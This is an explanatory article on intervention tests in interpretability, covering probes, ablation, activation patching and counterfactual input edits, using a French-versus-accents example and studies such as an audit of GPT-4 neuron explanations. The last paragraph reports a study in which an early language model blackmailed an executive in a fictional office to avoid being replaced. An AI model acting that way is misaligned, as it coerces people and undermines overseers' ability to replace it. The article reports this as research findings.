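# Intervention tests for checking that a model component computes its intended concept

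## What it means for a component to compute a concept

Intervention tests check what a part of a neural network computes. The experimenter changes the network's input or something inside the network and observes what else changes as a result. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these tests on claims like "this part of the model detects French" or "this part detects deception". The claims need testing because a part that becomes more active on French text may instead be responding to something that French text usually contains, such as accented letters.

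### From a single weight to a whole module

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Text enters as one list per word or word fragment, an image as one list per small square, and the network passes these lists through a series of layers. Most of the arithmetic happens in neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by its own constant, called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

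*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two neurons that receive the same two numbers, x and y. One computes x − y, the other y − x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their activations are 2 and 0 when x is 3 and y is 1, and 0 and 2 when the inputs are swapped. Both are zero exactly when x and y are equal, so the pair computes the concept "these two inputs are the same". Neither neuron does so alone, since the first is also zero whenever y is larger, and the second whenever x is larger. Geiger and his co-authors chose the weights by hand, so they already knew what the pair computes, but researchers studying a trained network have to find out.

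Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as keeping a running total, called the residual stream, at every position in the text. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and the output of a block of neurons, which transforms what has already arrived. The total after any layer is therefore the original input plus everything the layers so far have added.

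Claims about what a part detects concern parts of very different sizes. The word *component* covers them all.

| Component | What it is | What it produces on an input |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A constant that scales one number on its way into a neuron | One product |
| Neuron | A weighted sum followed by a simple rule | One number |
| Direction | A weighted combination of a layer's activations | One number |
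| Attention head | A unit that blends information from other positions into the current one | A list of numbers at each position |
| Circuit | Connected components that carry out one task together | The activations of all its members |
| Trained module | A whole block or sub-network, for instance a language identifier in front of a translator | A list of numbers, or a label |

The list includes directions because single neurons are often poor units of study. Barez and colleagues explain that many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A weighted combination of many neurons sometimes tracks one concept more cleanly than any of those neurons alone.

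### A French detector and its proxy

Suppose a researcher claims that some component of a translation model detects French. The concept is "this sentence is in French". An obvious proxy, meaning another property that usually occurs together with the concept and could drive the component instead, is the presence of accented letters. The researcher has 1,000 labelled sentences:

| | With accents | Without accents | Total |
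|---|---|---|---|
| French | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| English | 10 | 490 | 500 |

Suppose a test set has 500 French sentences, 460 of them with accents, and 500 English sentences, 10 of them with accents in words like "café". A component that responds only to accents would correctly classify 950 of the 1,000 sentences as French or English. Its 50 mistakes would be the 40 French sentences without accents and the 10 English sentences with them. A component can therefore reach 95 percent accuracy without being sensitive to French itself. Spot checks help little, because someone who looks at 20 random sentences has more than a one in three chance of seeing none of the mistakes.

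Whether a component computes a concept depends on both what makes it respond and how the rest of the model uses the response. A component in a translation model might respond exactly when the text is French, even though nothing later in the model depends on it. Or it might respond to accents, while the model relies on it to identify the input language. Barez and colleagues call a neuron a "blue" neuron only if its activation is large on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and manipulating it pushes the output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

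The optic tectum in the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the strike at prey. This gives biologists a good account of what the response is used for, but what it represents has been unresolved for decades. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) recall experiments in which frogs went after cardboard cutouts that shared only a worm's general shape and movement, and they note that researchers still argue about the content of the frog's prey signal.

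### Readable is not the same as used

Work on a component often begins with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) explains the method with almost the same example. A translation model processes English and French text, and a probe is trained to predict the language from the activations of the model's first layer. If the probe's error is low enough, the layer carries information about the language, but this does not show that the translation depends on that information.

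A probe can detect a concept after the last component that uses it, partly because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The probe also has its own weights, which may read a combination of activations that no later weights in the model read. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered, with high accuracy, concepts that were irrelevant to the model's task.

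Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a probe can decode a concept from activations that don't affect the model's answer. They trained a 12-layer image model to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten per picture. The model keeps a list of activations for each patch of the picture and another for a summary position. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing an object could decode the total count with over 90 percent accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced that patch's activations with those from a picture with a different count, the model's answer did not change. They tentatively suggest that by this stage the patches no longer pass information to the summary position, where the count is already fixed.

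In the middle layers, Huang and Chang found the reverse. The probe did badly on object patches, yet copying one such patch from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from one to two. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, though they add that the patch may be passing on some intermediate signal rather than the count itself. The experiment covers only one small model and 20 pairs of pictures, which is enough to show that probe results and causal effects can disagree in both directions but gives little evidence of how often they do.

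In a larger case, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a published probe for whether a statement is true on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion weights. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many separate directions. They sorted these directions into those that only the probe weighted heavily and those that also affected the model's True/False answer. Removing 16 of the shared directions flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for the same number of probe-only directions and 1 percent for random ones. The probe's output, however, changed about five times as much when they removed the probe-only directions as when they removed the shared ones. When they ranked the directions on half of the statements and measured flipped answers on the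 other half, the gap shrank to 12 percent for shared directions against 8.5 percent for probe-only ones, so the probe-only directions do have some effect on the answers. Still, how heavily the probe weighted a direction was a poor guide to how much the model's answers depended on it.

### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for a component to represent a concept, and a test for each. The component must carry information about the concept, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the component to misrepresent the concept.

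The standard measure of *information* is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 500 sentences in each language, the uncertainty about the language is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing only whether a sentence has accents reduces it to about 0.27 bits. A pure accent detector therefore carries about 0.73 bits of information about whether a sentence is French, and easily passes the first criterion.

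Testing for *use* requires changing something inside the model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example in which a researcher changes the internal value for "these" from plural to singular and checks whether the model now rates "apple" as more likely than "apples". In Harding's stricter version, the researcher makes the activation less informative about the concept, leaves its other information roughly unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Leaving the other information intact guards against a false positive. An attempt to erase whether a noun is singular or plural may also damage the model's information about the sentence's grammar, and the researcher may then wrongly attribute the worse output to the loss of the singular/plural information.

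This condition is a problem for the accent detector because its activation depends only on accents. Any change that makes the activation less informative about the language also makes it less informative about accents, and vice versa. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated and no intervention can change one while holding the other steady, it may be indeterminate which one the component represents. Tests on the activation alone therefore can't show whether the detector represents French or accents. Testing it on the 50 awkward sentences can, because its activation on those follows the accents.

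The test for *misrepresentation* starts from a model's mistake. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that a component encodes "waltzes" as a verb. The test changes that value to "noun", again leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the component had misrepresented the word.

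This third criterion is the disputed one. The argument for it starts from the point that information alone cannot be mistaken. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes this point by contrasting what can be learned from an object's causal history with what a representation is meant to stand for. Baker and colleagues give the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds identically to faces and outlets, then treated only as a carrier of information, its response accurately indicates "face or outlet". Its response to an outlet counts as an error only if we say that the area's job is to find people.

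Yetman leaves the criterion out. He requires that the internal state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He denies that correct representations by themselves explain success, or that incorrect ones by themselves explain failure. For example, a driver with a perfect map of Toronto will fail reliably if he always holds the compass the wrong way round, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about every other street.

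The map examples show that accuracy and success need not go together. But maps can still be in error, since a map that is wrong about most streets misrepresents them. Testing a detector also requires a standard of error for a practical reason. Without one, a researcher could explain away any unexpected response by redescribing the concept (for example, as "French, or English with a café in it"), and no result could count against the claim that the detector computes it.

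Geiger and colleagues, including Harding, keep the criterion and explain the trade-off it involves. Calling a response an error means preferring a simple description with a few exceptions over a more complicated one that fits every case. That trade-off is reasonable for a component that goes wrong on four sentences in a thousand, if the four have nothing in common, so we can describe the component as computing "French, with four errors". It is not reasonable for the accent detector, because "accents" is just as simple a description as "French" and leaves no errors.

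Suppose the translator uses the accent detector's activity as its sign that a sentence is French. On an English sentence containing "café", setting the component to its usual English value may well repair the translation. Under a relaxed version of Harding's test, which does not require holding the accent information fixed, the component would then count as a French representation that made a mistake. That verdict is defensible if the question is how the model uses the component. But the component is still not a French detector, if a *detector* is a component whose activity follows the concept even on inputs where only the concept or only its proxy is present.

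### Four interventions

A researcher can learn what makes a component respond by changing the model's input, but has to change something inside it to learn what the rest of the model does with that response.

- A counterfactual input edit alters the concept and leaves the proxy alone, or the reverse, for instance by stripping the accents from a French sentence to see whether the activation falls.
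- A concept intervention sets the component's value to "French" by hand while the model processes an English sentence, to see whether the output changes accordingly.
- Ablation takes away the component's contribution, putting zero, an average or a value from another input in its place, to see what the model can no longer do.
- Activation patching copies the component's activation on one sentence into the model's run on another, to see whether the output goes along with the copied value.

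## Stating the claim and its rivals so that a test can fail it

As it stands, "this component detects French" rules out very little, since a defender can redescribe the concept after the fact or say that the claim never covered the input in question. An experimenter who wants a result to count against the claim has to settle several things before running the test:

- which inputs count as French (for instance, those whose main verb is French, so that an English sentence containing "déjà vu" counts as English)
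- which range of inputs the claim covers, such as single sentences of French or English news text
- how high the activation must be before the component "responds"
- what the translator should do differently when the activation changes

A filled-in claim might be that, on single sentences of French or English news text, the activation exceeds 0.5 exactly when the main verb is French, and that copying the activation from a French sentence into the model's run on an English one makes the translator treat the English sentence as French in at least 80 percent of pairs. The two thresholds are illustrative, but an experiment's results could fail to meet either one.

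### An explanation as a set of strings

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied this kind of standard to published explanations. They treat an explanation of a neuron as the name of a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" names the set containing "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with infinitely many paraphrases such as "the year before 2002". Because the set is infinite, they test a finite sample of it together with strings from outside it, such as "pizza" and "$5.75". The explanation is correct on that test set if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that belongs to the named set and on none of the others.

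Many explanations are too vague to define an exact set. Even "between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 are included. More than 30 percent of the explanations that Huang and colleagues looked at contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings.

An explanation makes a Type I error when a string belongs to the set but doesn't activate the neuron, and a Type II error when a string outside the set does activate it. *Precision* is the share of strings in the set that activate the neuron, and *recall* is the share of activating strings that belong to the set. Both depend heavily on the test sentences. On the 1,000 sentences of the French example, a pure accent detector would reach 92 percent precision and 98 percent recall as a "French" detector, because so few of those sentences are French without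 accents or have accents without being French.

### The audit of 300 neurons

The explanations came from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment of some sample texts, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. About 1,700 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random.

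To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent of them valid and threw out the rest.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real ones do carry information. But the real explanations were the top 0.6 percent of the collection by GPT-4's scoring, and they still missed half of the text that activated the neurons. The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so GPT-4's score didn't help identify the most accurate of these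 explanations. The sample only contains GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, so it provides little evidence about the scoring of poor explanations.

Some of the errors suggest what the neurons responded to instead. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed days of the week that did not follow "on". Another supposedly responded to small or minor changes. Huang and colleagues wrote matched sentences that differed only in the adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and the activations were about as high for big changes as for small ones. They found such antonym errors in at least 6 of the 100 explanations they inspected. Most Type II errors involved a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation.

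### How a half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score

Huang and colleagues also show why GPT-4's score misses such errors. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten text excerpts, the five that activate the neuron most strongly and five drawn at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the explanation correctly predicts the neuron's response to them. The error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed 99.5 percent of the time. A test that samples "2000" and "2001" equally often would find a precision of 0.50.

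Precision and recall can also mislead if a researcher reports only one of them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets perfect recall because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, and "dog" gets perfect precision because every dog activates it. Only a measure that penalises both overly broad and overly narrow labels singles out "pet". They also tested 18 common measures by randomly removing or adding concept labels, and only five reliably dropped in response. Scores based on top-activating and random excerpts failed this test.

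*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tests a rule that predicts neuron activity without using the explanation or the text. OpenAI's files list each neuron's top-activating excerpts first, so the rule predicts activity on the first five excerpts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score somewhat. On randomly cut stretches of ordinary text, where excerpt order gives no such cue, a newer scoring model reached 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Explanations can therefore help to predict activations, but a score means little unless it is compared with that of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

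The range of inputs a claim covers also matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of sparse-autoencoder directions while varying the text collection, the random sample, the explaining model and the wording. A direction may well score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because its explanation holds for only one of them. But on one common score, even two collections of general web text shared fewer of their ten best-explained directions than chance would predict. A claim said to hold "on web text" should therefore come with results from more than one sample of such text.

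### Swapping the neurons' values

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test the second half of the claim, the effect on output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

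They built such tasks for several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. They swapped groups of neurons at once and compared ways of choosing the group. Neurons that GPT-4 had confidently labelled with the concept did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, except for numbers, where their accuracy was somewhat above random. Neurons chosen because they responded strongly to the concept's words, and weakly to other words, did far better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of these accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

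Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the behaviour, and even the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons. This gives some support to the view that GPT-4's explanations were right and the model spreads each concept over many neurons. But that view doesn't explain why choosing neurons by their explanations worked so much worse than simply ranking them by activation. The same layers contained neurons with more influence on the answer, and the explanations did not identify them.

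### What newer explanation methods have achieved

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote explanations from the words that a component promotes as well as from the inputs that activate it. One component activates on text about business competition and promotes words related to war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Explanations based on inputs better predicted what activates a component, those based on outputs better described its effects, and combinations usually did best at both.

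However, their input test is much easier to pass than that of Huang and colleagues. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not, and the explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation. An accent detector would easily pass as a French detector. In the output test, a judge has to pick which of three sets of texts was written under the component's influence, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

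A harder test, which *SAGE* (2025) calls generative accuracy, has a language model write new text from the explanation and checks whether the text activates the component. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of feedback to train a model to write explanations. For one direction in the language model Gemma-2-9B, the existing label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development", and text written from it did not activate the direction. The new explanation named the programming language Dart, and text written from it activated the direction strongly. On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the new explanations reached 46 and 55 percent generative accuracy, compared with 21 and 28 percent for the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public library of explanations. On one layer of the larger Gemma-2-27B, they reached only 27 percent, and their output score of 38 percent was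 barely better than guessing.

In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues trained a model to describe a direction without example texts, by adding the direction to the model's own activations. Its descriptions agreed with existing labels for at most 56 percent of directions sampled from across an autoencoder. Those labels come from activating texts, so agreement does not prove that a description is right. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) addresses vagueness by replacing free prose with a structured description language, which is close to what Huang and colleagues had recommended.

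These methods produce better hypotheses than the 2023 explanations did. But even the best method describes many components wrongly or incompletely, and tests of this kind still don't distinguish a concept from a correlated proxy.

### Six accounts of the same activity

A component that is more active on French text may be a French detector that the translator uses, but other explanations also fit this observation. The component may detect a proxy for French, such as accents, and the translator may use that instead. Or it may detect French without any later component using the result, much like the late-layer image patches in Huang and Chang's counting model.

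The component may also drive French-related output while responding to something else. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a direction in a late layer of a Gemma-2 model that promotes words like "hair". Amplifying it produced fluent text about a girl's hair, but none of the words that activated it most were related to hair. By contrast, a direction in an earlier layer responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 directions and found few that scored high on both input and output. Their input score only measures whether a direction responds to the same words that it promotes, so a French detector that promotes English translations would also score low.

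The component may also be one of several copies. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect grew and partly made up for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation comes from components that were already counteracting the signal and do so less once it is gone. Either way, removing one component can make it look less important than it is.

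Finally, the component may mix French with an unrelated concept, as many of the GPT-2 neurons seemed to. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to explain such neurons using several cooperating language models.

The table shows what each account predicts for the translator under the four interventions. The patch copies the activation from a French sentence without accents into the run on an English sentence without accents.

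| Account | Input edit: what the activation follows | Setting a high value on an English sentence | Ablation | Patch from unaccented French to unaccented English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used detector | Language | Model treats it as French | French translation gets worse | Model treats it as French |
| Used proxy detector | Accents | Model treats it as French | Translation of accented French gets worse | No change |
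| Detector that nothing reads | Language | No change | No change | No change |
| Driver that doesn't detect French | Neither | Model treats it as French | Effects appear on whatever inputs do activate it | No change |
| One of several copies | Language | Little or no change | Little change unless the other copies go too | Little change unless the other copies change too |
| Mixture of French and, say, legal wording | Language and legal wording | Model treats it as French, with side effects | French and legal text both get worse | Model treats it as French, perhaps with side effects |

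These are pure cases, and a real component may fall between them. No column is enough by itself. Input edits can't show whether the model uses a detector, and setting the value by hand can't distinguish a detector from a proxy or a driver. Ablation on ordinary French text gives nearly the same result for the first two rows, because most French sentences have accents.

The patch separates the first two rows only because its sentences have no accents. If the source were an accented French sentence, a proxy detector that the rest of the model uses would also pass. To tell a detector that the rest of the model doesn't use from one of several copies, the experimenter has to remove or swap the suspected copies together.

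### Causal claims without their assumptions

Even a well-chosen patch supports a claim about the model only under certain conditions. For instance, the patch must not work through a dormant pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use. Lin and Liu (2026) call such conditions *identification assumptions* in their position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. The term comes from econometrics and refers to what must be true for an observed effect to establish the claimed cause.

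Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section listing these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied, fully or in part, on a measure such as the size of an ablation effect instead of stating the assumptions behind it. In a second audit of 30 papers, two people again found no dedicated sections. They counted 19 or 26 papers that made this substitution, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

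The second audit adds little to what the first shows about the missing sections, because its coders read only abstracts and basic details, where nobody would expect to find such a section. The first audit covers few papers, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately, and at least one entry is doubtful. Huang and colleagues swapped activations, mostly in groups of neurons, and discuss at length whether neurons are the right unit, but Lin and Liu write that they removed single neurons and did not state their assumption that single neurons are the right unit.

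The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, though, since a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

1. state in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association
2. name the method by which it identifies the cause
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each
4. give, for each core assumption, a test, an estimate of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it
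5. discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed

They admit that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for substance.

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They use three levels of causal evidence. The lowest is association, such as a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The second is intervention, such as showing that changing an activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest is a counterfactual about a single case, such as showing that the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activation had been different. They judged 53.5 percent of 186 claims from 50 papers to be worded more strongly than the method supports, or 47 percent after setting aside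 conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding of claims under human supervision. When seven models repeated the coding, the share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 percent. The result depends heavily on how a few common verbs are read. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a claim at the highest level, while a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. A claim that follows the checklist could therefore be counted as overstated. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure concerns wording and should not count as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

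The checklist is still useful because authors who fill it in have to name the alternatives they have not ruled out and the models and tasks to which the result applies. A researcher who had only ablated the French component on ordinary French text would have to list accents among those alternatives.

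## Editing the input while holding the proxies fixed

A counterfactual input edit tests the first half of the French claim, that the activation follows the language rather than the accents. The test can use a pair of inputs, a grid that covers every combination of concept and proxy, or a series in which one quantity changes step by step.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in a single property. To test for accents, an experimenter can take the sentence "Le café est fermé" and strip its two accents. The result is still French, so the activation of a French detector should stay above its threshold, while that of an accent detector should fall below it. The test takes four steps:

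1. Write down what each rival account predicts for the edit.
2. Make the edit, and have someone who hasn't seen the activations confirm that the concept is still present.
3. Run the model on both versions and record the change in activation.
4. Compare that change with the effect of an irrelevant edit of the same size, such as misspelling two other letters.

Without the fourth step, a component that reacts to any misspelling would look like an accent detector.

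Changing the concept while keeping the proxy is harder. "Le chat dort" and "The cat is sleeping" both lack accents, so if only the French sentence activates the component, accents can't be the reason. But the translation changed every word, so the component may be responding to "le" rather than to French. Huang and colleagues' adjective pairs for GPT-2 neurons, such as "negligible" and "drastic", were much closer to minimal because only one word changed.

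### The crossed design

The crossed design combines both edits. Each sentence is either French or English, with or without accents, and the experimenter puts the same number of sentences in each of the four cells. Only 50 of the 1,000 sentences in the earlier test set were French without accents or English with them. In a crossed set with 100 sentences per cell, half are. The table shows how many sentences in each cell would activate each of four components.

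| Component responds to | French, accents | French, no accents | English, accents | English, no accents | Accuracy as a French detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Accents | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| French with accents | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| French or accents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75% |

The accent detector, which scored 95 percent on the earlier set, does no better than guessing on the balanced set. Whether a sentence has accents now gives no information about its language, compared with 0.73 bits before.

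The last two components have the same accuracy but fail on opposite cells, so an experimenter should report accuracy for each cell separately. The number of sentences in a cell also limits how precisely the error rate can be estimated. A component that makes no mistakes on 100 sentences in a cell could still have a true error rate of up to about 3 percent on such sentences, at the 95 percent confidence level.

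In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this logic to sparse-autoencoder directions that seem to detect reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning tends to contain words like "wait" and "therefore", so these words are an obvious proxy for it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 directions whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each direction into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the directions, depending on the combination.

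For the remaining directions, a language model searched for counterexamples. It wrote text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning text in ways that kept the meaning but lowered the activation. Ma and colleagues found no direction that passed all their tests.

The 45 to 90 percent figure comes from a fairly generous measure. Ma and colleagues compared the rise in activation with the spread among the tested texts, rather than with the activation on real reasoning, and they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. A direction that is nearly inactive on ordinary text could therefore count as word-driven after a small rise. The paraphrases are stronger evidence that the directions don't detect reasoning, since the reasoning was still present when the activation fell. But they come from a deliberate search for failures, so they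 can't be used to estimate how often the directions would fail on ordinary text.

### What each extra proxy costs

Accents are only one proxy for French. Each additional yes-or-no proxy doubles the number of cells, so a fully crossed design with *k* proxies needs 2^(*k*+1) cells. At 100 sentences per cell, three proxies require 1,600 sentences (16 cells) and ten require 204,800 (2,048 cells).

A smaller design crosses the concept with one proxy at a time, which takes four cells per proxy, or 40 for ten proxies. This can miss components that combine several cues. Suppose a component responds whenever a sentence contains at least two of ten typical French cues. It still responds to a French sentence with the accents removed, because many other cues remain, and it doesn't respond to an English sentence with accents added, because that sentence contains only one cue. The component would pass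 all ten tests, although an English sentence with both accents and a French surname might make it respond.

Some cells are also impossible to fill. Nobody can write a normal French sentence without French words, because the words are part of what makes it French. The experimenter then has to decide which properties are proxies and which belong to the concept, based on the stated rule for when the concept is present.

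### Changing one quantity in steps

In a graded test, the experimenter changes one quantity in small steps and compares the shape of the response with what the claim predicts. Under the filled-in French claim, a sentence is French if its main verb is French. Suppose the experimenter replaces the words of an English sentence with French ones, one at a time. If the claim is right, the activation should jump only when the main verb changes. A component that counts French words would become steadily more active, and an accent detector would respond at the first accented word. This series can distinguish components that respond the same way to fully English and fully French sentences.

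Graded tests played a large part in research on the curve neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls these probably the best-characterised neurons in the model and credits Cammarata and colleagues, who studied them in 2020. That team examined ten neurons in one layer, and one of the ten in particular detail. They divided the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

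- *Causality*: the neurons respond to curves and not to something that accompanies curves.
- *Generality*: they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
- *Purity*: they have no important second function.
- *Family*: together they cover curves of every orientation.

As evidence for causality, the team had a computer adjust an image until it activated a neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded varied images. They also traced which parts of real photographs drove the activation. For the neuron they studied in detail, the activation came from curves, which is evidence that it wasn't a clock detector, even though many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks. Causality here covers what makes the neuron respond, but not the neuron's effect on the classifier's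 answer.

To test purity, one member of the team sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He drew equal numbers of images from each range of activation and labelled them as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way or unrelated images. Nearly all the images with very strong activation contained curves, but such images are rare. When the team weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's total activity.

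The team attributed much of the remaining 45 percent to labelling mistakes, because a closer look at supposedly unrelated images often revealed faint curves. They may well be right, since the labeller reported that after hundreds of images he had trouble telling faint curves from illusions. But they found the faint curves with a visualisation built from the neuron's own inputs, and using it to correct the labels makes the neuron's real errors hard to find. A second labeller who had never seen the visualisation would have been a better check.

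The team tested generality with drawings, in which they could set the orientation and radius of a curve exactly. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neuron's response weakened as the curve turned away from its best orientation, but persisted over a wide range of radii. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

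The neuron also responded somewhat to straight edges at certain angles, so it might detect any shape with an edge in the right direction. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. These activated the neuron when one of the lines matched the direction of its preferred curve, but less strongly than curves did. When the team rounded the corner in steps, the response grew with each step. These drawings are better evidence than any collection of photographs that the neuron detects curves rather than edges, because they contained nothing else that might explain the difference.

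The same drawings showed that the neurons are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved their activation by several standard deviations. The claim that these neurons detect curves therefore holds for their overall pattern of response, but not for every image.

To test the family claim, the team rotated both photographs and drawings. As one neuron's response faded, another's rose, though the ten neurons left some gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton later ran the drawn-curve test on sparse-autoencoder directions from the same layer and found more curve detectors in several of the gaps.

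### The dose test for emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a graded test to study "emotion vectors" in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These vectors are directions that stand for concepts such as fear or calm. To find them, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed from each vector the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of features such as style and format.

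A vector made in this way could still respond to emotional vocabulary, so the researchers wrote prompts that differ only in a number. In one set, a user says they took some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, measured just before the model's reply.

Emotional words can't explain this result, because the words were the same in every version. If there were only one such prompt, the size of the number could explain it. To rule that out, a set of prompts has to include some in which a larger number is better news, such as how many months a person's savings will last.

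Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and added an emotion vector to its activations on the descriptions of some activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's ordinary activation predicted the model's choices.

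The vectors also changed the model's behaviour in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs without intervention. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent.

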